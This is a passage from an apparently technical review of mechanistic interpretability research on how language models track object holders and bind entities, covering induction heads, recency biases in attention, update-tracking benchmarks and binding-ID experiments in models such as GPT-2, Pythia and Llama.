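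An even simpler design than the one training produced shows more clearly why a single layer is enough. One head adds the names in the first and second places, and the other subtracts the name in the third, which gives (c + w) − w = c. Each head can attend to fixed positions, so neither needs to find where a name occurred before.

A standard one-layer model cannot form the induction circuit, so this one must select the name in some other way. A model can therefore choose between names without induction, even when the choice depends on which name occurred twice. This does not prove that GPT-2 small could work without its induction heads, or that large models use sums and differences. Adhikari suggests that models trained on many tasks at once may develop more complicated circuits than any one of the tasks requires.

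The small model's task was also easy. The names always appeared in the same three positions, and without positional information the model's accuracy fell to about 70%. There are only 60 possible sequences (30 ordered pairs of names, each with two possible repeats), and every training batch contained all of them. The perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the model can handle unfamiliar names or longer inputs. Even one added sentence that mentions Mary again would break the format. The evidence for a general rule has to come from the analysis of the attention heads.

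### Differences between training runs

Everything known about the circuit in GPT-2 small comes from one trained model. The result of training can depend on the seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. They used the sentence about Mary and John and counted the ability as present if "Mary" was the model's most likely next token at the end of training. They report that the ability is often missing from most seeds at around the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

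Simple copying was much more reliable. On a task in which a string of numbers starts to repeat and the model has to supply the last one, all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The heads that mattered for this task included one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token to be copied. A model of roughly this size can therefore have a working copying circuit and still fail to choose the right name, which is some of the most direct evidence that the circuit is not enough for even the easier of the two name tasks.

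The test was strict, though, because "Mary" had to be more likely than every other token in the vocabulary, not just "John". GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but that probability averages only 49%. Some of the seeds that failed may have ranked "Mary" above "John" but a word like "the" above both. The result also depends on a single sentence, and Baherwani and colleagues found that different examples of the same task can become solvable at different points in training.

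When models did gain the ability, they gained it abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues compared a model's last saved version that failed with its first that succeeded. They ran the sentence through the earlier version but replaced some heads' attention patterns with those from the later one. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the difference, so the earlier version already had much of what it needed to output "Mary" and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. One of these heads, which resembled a name mover, attended strongly from the final "to" to "John" in the earlier version but mostly to "Mary" in the later one.

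A circuit found in one model is therefore one solution that training can reach. Models trained from other seeds may reach it later or never, and the 2026 experiments do not establish whether those that succeed all use the seven classes of heads. An account of holder tracking based on a single small model would likewise leave open whether other models use the same mechanism.

### An induction head that prefers the later match

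A circuit that completes Python code has to break the same kind of tie that strict induction leaves between John and Sue in the ball story. Python programmers can describe a function in a short text called a docstring, which often lists the function's arguments (its named inputs) in order, each on a line that begins with ":param". If the arguments are load, size, files and last, and the docstring has covered load and size, the next line should begin ":param files".

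Researchers studied this task in a four-layer attention-only model trained on English and Python. The model chose the right name about 75% of the time, but it might have done so by counting lines or by suppressing names already used, much as GPT-2 small suppresses John. The researchers added extra names to the function so that neither method would work. Accuracy fell to 56%, still far above the 17% expected from guessing, and they traced the mechanism that remained.

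In the function's list of arguments, two of the circuit's heads attend a short distance back and carry "size" forward, first to the comma after it and then to "files", so the vector at "files" records that "size" came before it. At the last ":param", an induction head attends to tokens that followed an earlier ":param" and copies "size" from there. Two heads in the last layer then match this "size" with the one recorded at "files", and copy "files". The circuit has eight heads, including a few in supporting roles. With all other heads patched out, it still chose the right name 42% of the time.

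The tie arises because both "load" and "size" follow an earlier ":param". The induction head attended much more to "size", the later of the two. This preference came from a head in the first layer that attends less to the start of the text the further along it is, which gives a rough measure of how much text has come before. When the researchers swapped this head's attention patterns between the two names, the induction head preferred "load". The position information that the model adds to each token before the first layer was a more obvious explanation, but swapping it between the two names hardly changed the induction head's attention.

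Induction in a tiny but real language model can therefore depend on position as well as on matching tokens, and the rule [A][B] ... [A] can become biased toward the latest [B]. In the ball story, such a rule would select Sue over John because her name comes later in the text, so it would fail on a sentence that mentions the later gift first.

The same induction head also behaves differently at different tokens, so whether a head counts as an "induction head" can depend on the token examined. It performs induction at ":param", but at a comma in the list of arguments it is one of the two heads that carry "size" forward by attending a token or so back. A follow-up analysis of its attention across 5,000 ordinary prompts found many more patterns, which also affected the model's performance.

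### Features for the first and second character

The position signal in GPT-2 small identifies a person by their place in the sentence. A four-layer model trained on simple children's stories appears to have something closer to a label for each character. Sparse autoencoders trained on this model produced one feature for the first character in a story and another for the second. In a story that begins "Once upon a time Tim met his friend Sally", the first feature is active at later mentions of Tim and the second at later mentions of Sally. The same two features would work for any other pair of names. They resemble the ordering IDs that researchers have studied in much larger models.

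An informal research note on these features conjectures that when a story shows that Tim owns a hammer, the model might write "owned by the first character" into the vector at "hammer" and pass this mark on to later mentions of the hammer. If the text then reads "Tim's", a head at the "'s" could attend to any token with that mark and copy it. This would let the model work with short labels and fetch the words at the end, instead of carrying the names "Tim" and "hammer" through the whole computation.

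The idea is attractive because it would link people to objects, which the indirect-object task doesn't require. But the evidence is for the labels for characters, not the mechanism for ownership. The note's writer recalls once finding a feature for an object owned by the second character, but had trouble finding it again.

The conjecture also describes a fixed owner, but the ball changes hands. In "John gave the ball to Sue", the word "ball" comes before "Sue", so it can't carry a mark for her. That mark could first appear at "Sue" or at a later token, such as "ball" in "The ball now belongs to". By then the model would have to choose between a mark for the second character, John, and one for the third, Sue.

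### What these mechanisms would do with the ball

Together, the mechanisms found in small models could complete the ball story correctly without any record of who has the ball. John occurs twice, so a circuit like the one in GPT-2 small would suppress him and leave Mary and Sue. Strict induction from the final "to" would promote John and Sue but not Mary. Only Sue would be promoted and not suppressed. No one has shown that a model answers this way, but a correct answer of "Sue" would not be evidence against it.

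In small models, attention can narrow the answer to names in the text, mark a name as already used, and favour the later of two matches. But none of the tasks involves one object passing between several people, or two objects with different holders, so the results don't show whether a model of any size represents who has what.

Adding the sentence "Sue gave the ball to Mary" would expose the shortcut. All three names would then occur twice, and each would follow "to" once. Counting repeats and matching the word "to" would no longer distinguish Mary from John or Sue, so a model that still gave the right answer would have to use the order of the gifts, or at least the order in which the text mentions them.

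## Finding the most recent of several gifts

Strict induction leaves John and Sue tied in the ball story, because both names follow an earlier "to". If the induction head also attends more to later matches, as the one in the small code-completing model did, it copies "Sue". This answer is correct, but it doesn't depend on the ball. The circuit would be just as likely to output "Sue" after "The letter now belongs to", even though there is no letter in the story.

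The preference for later matches is an extra assumption, and it may not always hold. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that language models favour information near the start of a text as well as near its end, even when shuffling has removed the meaning. Its ablations confirm that induction heads matter for this kind of retrieval. Heads attend to the start of a text by default, which could bias an induction head toward an early match. In the ball story, a head with that bias would copy "John".

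A match on "to" alone is also weak. Induction heads can match several tokens at once, and *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that tokens after longer matches receive more attention. In a 7-billion-parameter model, tokens after a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as tokens after a one-token match. This preference makes no difference in the ball story, because "belongs to" occurs only once.

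If the last sentence were "Most recently, someone gave the ball to", the head could skip the gift of the book without any internal link between people and objects, because the question repeats the story's wording. The words "gave the ball to" come right before the recipient in both gifts of the ball, but in "Tom gave the book to Ann", counting back from "Ann", only "to" matches before the wording differs. A test of holder tracking should therefore phrase the question differently from the events.

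### Five versions of the story

Small changes to the story distinguish strict induction from other rules. Every version in the table ends with "The ball now belongs to". The entries are each rule's predictions, not experimental results.

| Story | Strict induction, latest match | Last name in the text | Last-mentioned recipient of the ball | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary gave the ball to John. John gave the ball to Sue. | Sue | Sue | Sue | Sue |
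| Mary gave the ball to John. John gave Sue the ball. | John | Sue | Sue | Sue |
| Mary gave the ball to John. Sue was given the ball by John. | John | John | Sue | Sue |
| Mary gave the ball to John. John gave the ball to Sue. Sue gave the book to Tom. | Tom | Tom | Sue | Sue |
| John gave the ball to Sue. Before that, Mary gave the ball to John. | John | John | John | Sue |

Strict induction gets only the original story right. In the two versions that reword the second gift, the only earlier "to" comes before "John", so induction predicts "John". The version that adds the gift of the book has a later "to" before "Tom", so induction predicts "Tom". The last version mentions the earlier gift second, so induction predicts "John" although Sue has the ball.

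Choosing the last-mentioned recipient of the ball is a much better rule. To follow it, a model must work out who received what, regardless of the grammar, and the rule can be distinguished from true holder tracking only in the version that presents events out of order.

That version would still miss some shortcuts. Suppose a model promotes names that follow "to" and suppresses names that occur twice, as the mechanisms in small models might. John occurs twice in the out-of-order story, so this model would correctly answer "Sue". In the story with the book, it would wrongly answer "Tom", because Tom is the only name that follows "to" and occurs only once. An experiment needs several versions because a wrong rule can pass any single one.

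A model that answers all five correctly could still rely partly on strict induction. If it does, changing "gave the ball to Sue" to "gave Sue the ball" should reduce the margin between the logits of "Sue" and "John", even if the model still predicts "Sue", and the size of that drop would be more informative than the answer.

No published experiment appears to have used this set of stories. The closest test in everyday language is a small one in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). In its stories, Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats apples and bananas, and the model has to complete "The light is turned". The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-2, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 500 stories at each length, with a worked example in each prompt. The larger models did best, and every model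 got worse as the stories grew longer.

Exact matching could not link "turned" in the question to "turns" in the events. It could link the question to earlier completions of the same phrase, but these would be out of date if Alice had used the switch since. The larger models' success therefore suggests that they use something more than strict induction. The test is otherwise easy, because it involves one object with two possible states and the events always appear in order.

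Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, came closer to separating the last event from the last mention. In their dialogues, a user changes a preference, such as a favourite way of learning, and later mentions the old choice while making clear that it no longer applies. Moving this reminder closer to the question, without otherwise changing the messages, raised the share of outdated answers from Qwen2.5-7B from 14.8% to 36.7%, so this model was partly following the last mention. GPT-4o, a larger model, gave no outdated answers in either position.

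Guo and colleagues also wrote warehouse and software logs in which some operations take effect only when a later line confirms them. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 questions about these logs correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each operation took effect on the line that described it. The sample is small, and these logs also contain long chains of dependent transfers, which are hard for a separate reason.

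### How strong the preference must be

The sentence "John gave the ball to Sue." has seven tokens, counting the full stop, so in a story made of such sentences the recipients are seven positions apart. Suppose an induction head's score falls by b for each token of distance. The score then falls by 7b from one gift to the gift before it. If we ignore all other tokens, the latest of n gifts gets the share

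w = 1 / (1 + r + r² + ... + rⁿ⁻¹), where r = e^(−7b)

The latest of ten gifts gets about 30% of the weight when b = 0.05 (r is about 0.70) and about 75% when b = 0.2 (r is about 0.25). If the head had no preference for recent text, each gift would get 10%.

Even 30% of a head's attention can be enough to favor the latest recipient. The next largest share is about 21%, so if the ten recipients are all different people, the latest name still gets the largest boost. But a head adds up what it copies from every position, so someone who received the ball more than once earlier could get a larger boost than the latest recipient.

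Suppose John and Sue pass the ball back and forth ten times and Sue gets it last. With b = 0.05, the five gifts to Sue have a combined share of 59% and the five to John have 41%. With b = 0.2, the shares are 80% and 20%. Sue stays ahead because each gift to John comes just before a gift to her, but with b = 0.05 almost half of her total comes from her four earlier gifts, which no longer matter.

Four gifts are enough to produce a wrong answer. Mary gives the ball to John, John gives it back, Mary gives it to John again, and John gives it to Sue. The table shows each person's share.

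| Person | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sue (holder) | 39% | 76% |
| John (two earlier gifts) | 41% | 20% |
| Mary (one earlier gift) | 19% | 5% |

With b = 0.05, the gift to Sue still has the largest single share, but John's two shares add up to more. A model that relied on this head would therefore tend to name people who had held the ball often. We would not expect this error from a model that tracks the holder.

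A steady fall in score with distance is itself a simplification. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. If several keys are alike except for position, the score of a key at distance d is a sum of cosines:

s(d) = w₁ cos(θ₁d + ψ₁) + w₂ cos(θ₂d + ψ₂) + ...

Guo and colleagues prove that an attention score with rotary encoding cannot keep falling at all distances, because the cosines in it rise again. In their example with a single cosine that repeats every ten tokens, a current value at distance 1 gets about six times as much attention as an old value at distance 5. If both values are five tokens further back, the old value gets six times as much as the current one, although their order has not changed. A real head combines many cosines and may favour recent tokens over all the distances that occur in practice.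 The proof shows only that rotary encoding does not guarantee this.

A model could avoid relying on distance if an earlier layer marked the current holder. But under softmax, a fixed score advantage gives the marked name a smaller share of attention as the number of competitors grows. If the marked name scores 5 more than every other recipient, its share is about 94% with ten gifts in total and 27% with 400. If the score instead falls steadily with distance, the latest gift's share levels off as the story grows, at about 30% for b = 0.05, so very long stories could distinguish the two mechanisms.

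### Remembering the last value written

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem to remembering a single digit. Their flip-flop strings consist of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by 0 or 1. The digit after "read" must equal the digit after the most recent "write". In "write 0, ignore 1, write 1, ignore 0, read", the next digit is 1.

For this task, the model must match the current "read" with the latest "write". Strict induction is the wrong rule because it would look for an earlier "read" and copy the digit after it, which may be out of date.

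Liu and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer, that can do this. The first layer marks every digit that follows a "write", much as a previous-token head would. The second layer attends to the marked digits, with a score that rises with position, and copies the latest. The mark adds more to the score than position can, so marked digits always score higher than unmarked ones. The score must also rise steeply enough with position for the latest marked digit to get almost all the attention weight. This is match-and-copy attention weighted strongly toward recent text, and it resembles an induction circuit whose query always matches "write".

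Transformers did not reliably learn such a solution. Liu and colleagues trained them on strings of 512 symbols in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore", then tested them on strings in which 98% or only 10% were. At 98%, the last "write" was often far away, and at 10%, there were many old digits to reject. Their main model, which had six layers and 19 million parameters, made no errors on new strings like those in training. It made occasional errors on both other kinds, and the error rate varied widely between training runs.

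Across 10,625 trained transformers, changes in size, architecture and training settings reduced errors, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but none reliably eliminated them. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings worked best, and 6 of 25 such runs had no detected errors. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, made no errors in any of 100 runs, with one twentieth of the training. The LSTM's success shows that the task could be learned from the original data. Transformers could in principle represent the solution, but training usually produced a less reliable one.

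Soft attention may be part of the cause. If all scores must lie between −σ and σ, no position in a text of T tokens can get more than this share of the weight:

e^σ / (e^σ + (T − 1)e^(−σ))

For any fixed σ, the limit approaches zero as T grows. Spreading attention over "ignore" instructions need not cause errors, because the head can learn to copy nothing from them. Old "write" instructions are more harmful because, with only two possible digits, repeated writes of the wrong one add up, as the gifts to John did.

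Diffuse attention cannot be the whole explanation, though, because sharpening attention helps only if the scores already favour the right position. Liu and colleagues added a training penalty for spreading attention widely, which cut errors about tenfold. But some of the resulting heads put nearly all their weight on the wrong "write", including one near the start of the string.

### Hundreds of updates

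Later studies gave large language models a similar task in ordinary words. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) used lists in which categories such as "visual art" or "landform" repeatedly receive new values. The main experiment had 46 categories with 3 to 400 values each, listed in random order with no category appearing twice in a row. The model then had to report the latest value for every category.

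Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, so it dropped about as much between 10 and 100 values as between 4 and 40. At 400 values per category, the largest models were still relatively accurate, while nearly all the medium-sized ones had dropped to zero accuracy. Telling the models to forget or ignore earlier values helped very little. Psychologists call this pattern proactive interference, in which earlier material makes later material harder to recall.

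To separate the effect of interference from that of text length, Wang and Sun also kept the list the same length and changed how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick scored almost 100% with two categories and less than 5% with all 46, so length alone does not explain the failures.

This control also complicates the diluted-attention explanation. Each category had at least 125 values whether the model reported two categories or 46, so Maverick could find the latest value among more than a hundred old ones when it had only a few categories to report. The prompt named the relevant categories both before and after the list, which may have allowed the model to process their values differently as it read. Some of the decline in the main experiment may come from reporting 46 categories at once rather than from competition among the values within each category.

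Guo and colleagues isolated that competition better by repeatedly changing one item's value and adding unrelated lines to control the length. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect when the item never changed, but in texts of the same length, its accuracy fell as the number of old values rose. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right item, so it almost never confused one item with another.

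In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models lists with 3 to 300 values for each of 46 categories. They asked for either the first or the latest value in every category, using the same lists for both questions. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models scored higher overall on first values, whereas people in comparable experiments usually recall newer material better.

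The gap between recall of first and latest values varied greatly across models. On a summary score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 reached 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus reached 178.4 and 170.3. Larger models were better at recalling first values, but size explained only 6% of the variation in scores for latest values. Wang and Sun had found a clearer benefit of size. Chattaraj and Raj attribute the difference partly to having included more models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

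The errors also differed between the two questions. When asked for the latest value, models gave an earlier value from the same category in 56.1% of their errors, no value in 42.5%, and an invented value in only 0.2%. When asked for the first value, they gave another value from the same category in 46.0% of their errors and no value in 50.8%. Attention to old values alone would not directly explain the missing answers.

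The three studies disagree about which old values models give by mistake. Wang and Sun found that errors at first clustered just before the latest value, then spread to much earlier values as the list grew, with more invented values in the longest lists. In Chattaraj and Raj's shortest lists, wrong answers about the latest value came mostly from near the beginning. When Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with eight old values, 44% of the errors named the most recent old value, compared with the 12.5% expected if the model had picked old values at random.

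An attention head whose score falls steadily with distance would produce the pattern in Qwen, while a bias toward the start of the text would produce the errors in the shortest lists. The studies used different models and questions, so both biases may exist, but no single preference for recent text accounts for all the results.

A steady fall in score from newer to older values also doesn't explain why accuracy keeps dropping over hundreds of values when they are all different, because the latest value would keep the largest share of attention however long the list became. A fixed advantage for the current value has the same problem if the model always outputs the top candidate, because the current value would still beat every rival. Soft attention needs something more to produce errors, such as scores that vary from one value to the next. With that variation, adding old values raises the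 chance that at least one of them scores higher than the current value.

Chattaraj and Raj also found that many models' accuracy for the latest value swung widely rather than declining smoothly. With 200 or more values per category, it was often above 85% on one random list and below 5% on another. They suggest that attention concentrates on either early or recent text, but they did not measure attention and describe this explanation as unconfirmed.

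Some models can now find the latest value of an item that has been overwritten many times. When Guo and colleagues gave one item 256 old values and allowed brief written reasoning, GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Written reasoning lets a model search the list in several steps, so these correct answers are weak evidence about whether a single pass through the network can select the latest value.

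### Which heads choose the latest value

We cannot tell from the accuracy figures which heads select a value or whether those heads perform induction. Guo and colleagues probed the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B for the current value in cases where the model had answered with an old one. The probes gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%, compared with at most 6.4% for shuffled labels. The current value was usually still readable, so the model more likely failed to select it than to retain it.

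They also compared heads that copy a value when it appears only once with heads that attend to the latest of several values. Only two of the eight heads that most favoured the latest value were among the top sixteen copying heads, and the two rankings were uncorrelated across all heads. So finding the heads that copy a name is not enough to identify the ones that attend to Sue rather than John.

Pythia-160M was small enough for Guo and colleagues to test every head. On prompts that overwrote a value four times, the model was right 71.9% of the time, and old values made up 78% of its errors. Removing the heads that seemed to promote old values corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors on new examples, compared with 8.7% for random heads from the same layers. Removing the heads that seemed to favour the current value had little more effect than removing random ones, possibly because other heads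 could take over.

In one influential head, in layer 8, the old values together can receive more attention than the current value. When the model answered correctly, this head gave the current value an average share of 0.75. When the model gave an old value, the current value's share was 0.40 and the old values shared the other 0.60. The strongest old value typically got only about 1.3 times as much attention as the current one. What the head copied from the current value had barely changed, so the problem was where it attended, not how it copied.

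Individual heads can also have opposite effects. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that removing one head from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model increased the margin between the right value and its competitor, while removing another reduced it. The second head appears to counteract the influence of recent text. Averaging attention over all heads could hide these opposing effects.

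In another Pythia head, Guo and colleagues traced the problem to the keys. Replacing a selected set of inputs to those keys with ones from successful runs restored 75% of the lost margin between the current and old values, compared with 6% for random inputs. They did not establish that the selected inputs encode the order of the updates. The inputs might instead encode a signal that usually accompanies the order, such as distance from the question, or ordering IDs, which mark entities by their place in a sequence. Guo and colleagues also did not identify the head as an induction head.

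## Linking people and objects by order of mention

When the story contains only the ball, a model can find Sue by picking the latest gift. If Tom has also given the book to Ann, the model needs binding to link Ann to the book and Sue to the ball. Much of the research on binding uses boxes instead of people. In the box task, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023, a text describes what several boxes contain. In its simplest form, the model reads "The apple is in Box 1, the computer is in Box 2" and has to complete "Box 1 contains the".

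The full task has seven boxes and up to twelve operations that change their contents. The model must then list what each box holds. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) separated out the boxes that no operation had affected, because a model can get those right by copying the initial description. Tang and colleagues summarise the results as showing that models can follow several changes to a limited extent and that training on code helps significantly. The early results suggested that a model needs at least 13 billion parameters and 500 billion extra tokens of code, or 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of code. Drożdż and Heilbron, whose much smaller models did well on stories, argue, however, that tracking objects through abstract boxes is fundamentally different from what readers do with ordinary text.

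Most research on the mechanism uses a static version of the task, in which nothing moves. This version tests binding by itself.

### A circuit that looks up a box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traces how Llama-7B, an open model from 2023, solves the static task. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes labeled with random letters. One might begin "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and, after five more boxes, end with "Box F contains the". The model chose the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

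The list names the object before the box, while the question names the box first. Prakash and colleagues chose this order so that the model could not answer just by finding the longest stretch of text identical to the question. If the list had read "Box F contains the apple", an induction head that matches several tokens could have copied "apple". In the reversed order, the final "the" matches the "the" before every object in the list, so strict induction favors no object over the others. At the "F" in the question, it would predict a comma, because a comma followed the earlier "F".

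The researchers worked backwards from the answer with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-2 small. They found a circuit of 72 heads, counting a head once for each position where it acts. The table lists the circuit's four groups of heads in the order information passes through them.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | "F" in the list | Gather information from the clause about Box F |
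| Position detectors | 20 | "F" in the question | Pick up the position of the right object in the list |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Final "the" | Bring this position to the end of the text |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Final "the" | Attend to "apple" and copy it |

The role of the structure readers is the least certain. Prakash and colleagues named them for attending mainly to words in their own clause, but could not establish what they pass on. Ablating them lowered the model's accuracy only from 66% to 58%.

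The position detectors matter far more, and without them accuracy fell to 4%. They read from the earlier mention of the same box, so this step connects two occurrences of its letter. Duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small similarly connect the second "John" to the first and pass on position information.

The transmitters then copy the position to the final "the", where it enters the value fetchers' queries. The fetchers attend directly to "apple" and copy it, rather than reading a copy stored at the box label.

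With the outputs of all other heads replaced by their averages, the circuit still chose the right object 66% of the time, while random circuits of the same size almost never did. Ablating the value fetchers left the isolated circuit with no correct answers, but the full model was still right 19% of the time, so the circuit leaves out other heads that can partly do what the value fetchers do.

Some of the labels may also oversimplify what the heads do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI system re-examine the circuit with standard tools such as activation patching. It found that several "value fetcher" heads did not consistently behave as described.

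### Patching the position of the answer

The most informative experiment tested what the detectors and transmitters carry. In a shortened example, the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, then asks about Box X, so the answer is "document". A second prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, then asks about Box C. The researchers inserted the detectors' and transmitters' outputs from the second prompt into the first. The model's answer to the first prompt then depends on what these outputs contain.

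| What the heads carry | Expected answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| The object | "computer" |
| The label of the queried box | No match, because the original prompt has no Box C |
| The object's place in the list | "cross" |

The patch shifted the answer towards "cross", an object that appears neither in the second prompt nor in the box that the first prompt asks about. Its only connection to the second prompt is its place in the list.

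Strict induction predicts a different outcome. An induction head's output contains the token it copied, so patching it from the second prompt should promote a word from that prompt, such as "computer". A signal that identified the box by its letter would have nothing to match. The cross is also the last object in this short illustration, so a preference for recent text could favour it too, but the test prompts had seven boxes and asked about different ones.

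The value fetchers behaved more like induction heads in this respect. When the researchers patched the fetchers' outputs, the model gave the object from the second prompt.

The position patch often failed in follow-up tests when the researchers added words or changed the commas in the prompt that supplied the signal. The transmitters produced the expected object in 34% to 38% of these cases, well above chance. Adding another object and box to that prompt lowered the figure to 25% when the pair came at the start, but only to 31% when it came at the end. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model numbers the pairs from the start of the text. The signal may also reflect how the text relates the object to the box, since the figure was only 18% when the queried clause stated that the object was "not in" the box.

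### The effect of fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions, which are copies of the model trained further on new material. Vicuna, fine-tuned on users' conversations with chatbots, scored 67% on the box task. Goat and FLoat, fine-tuned on arithmetic, both scored 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the task.

Without adjustment, the original model's circuit kept 97% of Vicuna's accuracy and 88% to 89% of the two arithmetic models' accuracy. Goat's own circuit was larger, with 175 heads. It included all five of the original structure readers, six of the seven transmitters, 16 of the 20 detectors and 27 of the 40 value fetchers. The groups had the same functions as in the original circuit, so fine-tuning seems to have extended the circuit without replacing it.

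To find out which step had improved, the researchers gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned version the same prompt, then patched the output of one group of heads from the fine-tuned version into Llama-7B. Patching the value fetchers raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Patching the position transmitters also helped substantially.

The first result is not very surprising, because the value fetchers' output already contains the chosen object. Patching it may do little more than copy the fine-tuned model's answer into Llama-7B. The transmitters mainly carry position, so their effect is stronger evidence that the fine-tuned models produce a clearer position signal. Both patches also show that the models encode this information in compatible ways.

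Another result suggests that Llama-7B could have done better with the heads it already had. When the researchers kept only the heads in Goat's circuit and averaged out the rest, Llama-7B scored 77%, 11 percentage points higher than the intact model. They suspect that some of the averaged-out heads work against the right answer.

### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt studied how a model represents the link between a person and a place, rather than the attention heads that use the link. In their main example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. They propose that the model gives Alice and France one internal tag, which they call a binding ID, and Bob and Thailand another, and that it answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country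 with Bob's tag.

In their account, a binding ID is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word. For the k-th pair, the activations at the person e and the country a are roughly

E = f(e) + b(k) and A = g(a) + c(k)

where f and g represent the words themselves, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the binding ID. If this is right, an experimenter can change who goes with which country without changing any words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over 500 texts. They then used this difference to swap the IDs in LLaMA-30B, a larger model from the same family as Llama-7B. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that matched the text.

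| Swapped IDs | Asked about Alice | Asked about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries | 0% | 3% |
| The two people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the countries' IDs made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's IDs as well cancelled the effect, as the formula predicts. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

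Feng and Steinhardt also changed the apparent positions of words, which the models' rotary encoding let them do without altering the rest of each word's vector. When they swapped the apparent positions of Alice and Bob, the answers hardly changed. The ID therefore seems to be part of the word's vector by the time the model processes the question, and not to depend on the word's position at that point. Moving a country later in the text made it somewhat more likely as an answer whichever person the question was about, so this bias toward recent text is separate from the binding.

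The same IDs work for different kinds of facts. In a task with three people and three countries, erasing the IDs reduced accuracy to about chance. IDs estimated from sentences about favourite foods restored it to 80%, and even IDs from a task about coloured shapes restored it to 71%. Swapping IDs became more effective as models grew larger.

A model can also link items without binding IDs. In one multiple-choice task, each answer option had a letter, and the model had to name the letter of the right option. In this task, a 13-billion-parameter model stored each letter together with its option instead of giving both a shared tag. For the ball, the equivalent would be to store "Sue" and "ball" in one vector, which would need no numbering.

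### Numbering entities by order

Binding IDs are consistent with the Llama-7B circuit if the tag is a number that reflects order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, call this number an ordering ID. They collected the activations at the box label in the question and found the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction ordered the labels by their position in the list, regardless of which letter each label used.

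Dai and colleagues then edited the activations along this direction. In one text, the boxes held, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the question was about the first box. Editing by one step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Larger edits gave "map" again, then "string", "watch" and "meat". The edits skipped "coat", which suggests that the ordering ID is continuous, so equal steps do not always land on the next object. The method also worked in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

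The ordering ID represents an entity's place in the order of mention, not its token position. When the researchers put filler of varying length before the list, the signal still followed the order of the boxes and was almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler.

The ordering ID also appears when the text doesn't place the objects in the boxes. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention the same objects and boxes without that relation, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The signals of the first object and the first box still matched closely, as did those of later pairs. The ordering ID therefore provides a number that the model can use for binding, but something else must represent whether the apple is in the box, next to it or unrelated to it. If the text reads "Sue saw the ball", matching numbers alone would not show whether Sue has the ball or only saw it.

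*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also locates binding in a small part of the activations, a set of directions that encode which entity has which attribute. These directions kept their overall structure when the researchers shuffled the text, and editing the activations along them still changed the model's answers.

### Three mechanisms at once

Position works well as a tag in short lists and poorly in long ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 pairs or triples. They found that models combine three mechanisms:

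- The positional mechanism looks for the entity at a certain place in the list.
- The lexical mechanism looks for whatever goes with the entity named in the question.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model has already retrieved by way of the entity in the question.

A single patch can distinguish the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second text and inserted it into the run on the original, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The positional mechanism should then produce "jam", because Ann comes second in the second text and jam is the second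 item in the original. The lexical mechanism should produce "ale", which Ann loves in the original. The reflexive mechanism should produce "pie", the answer in the second text.

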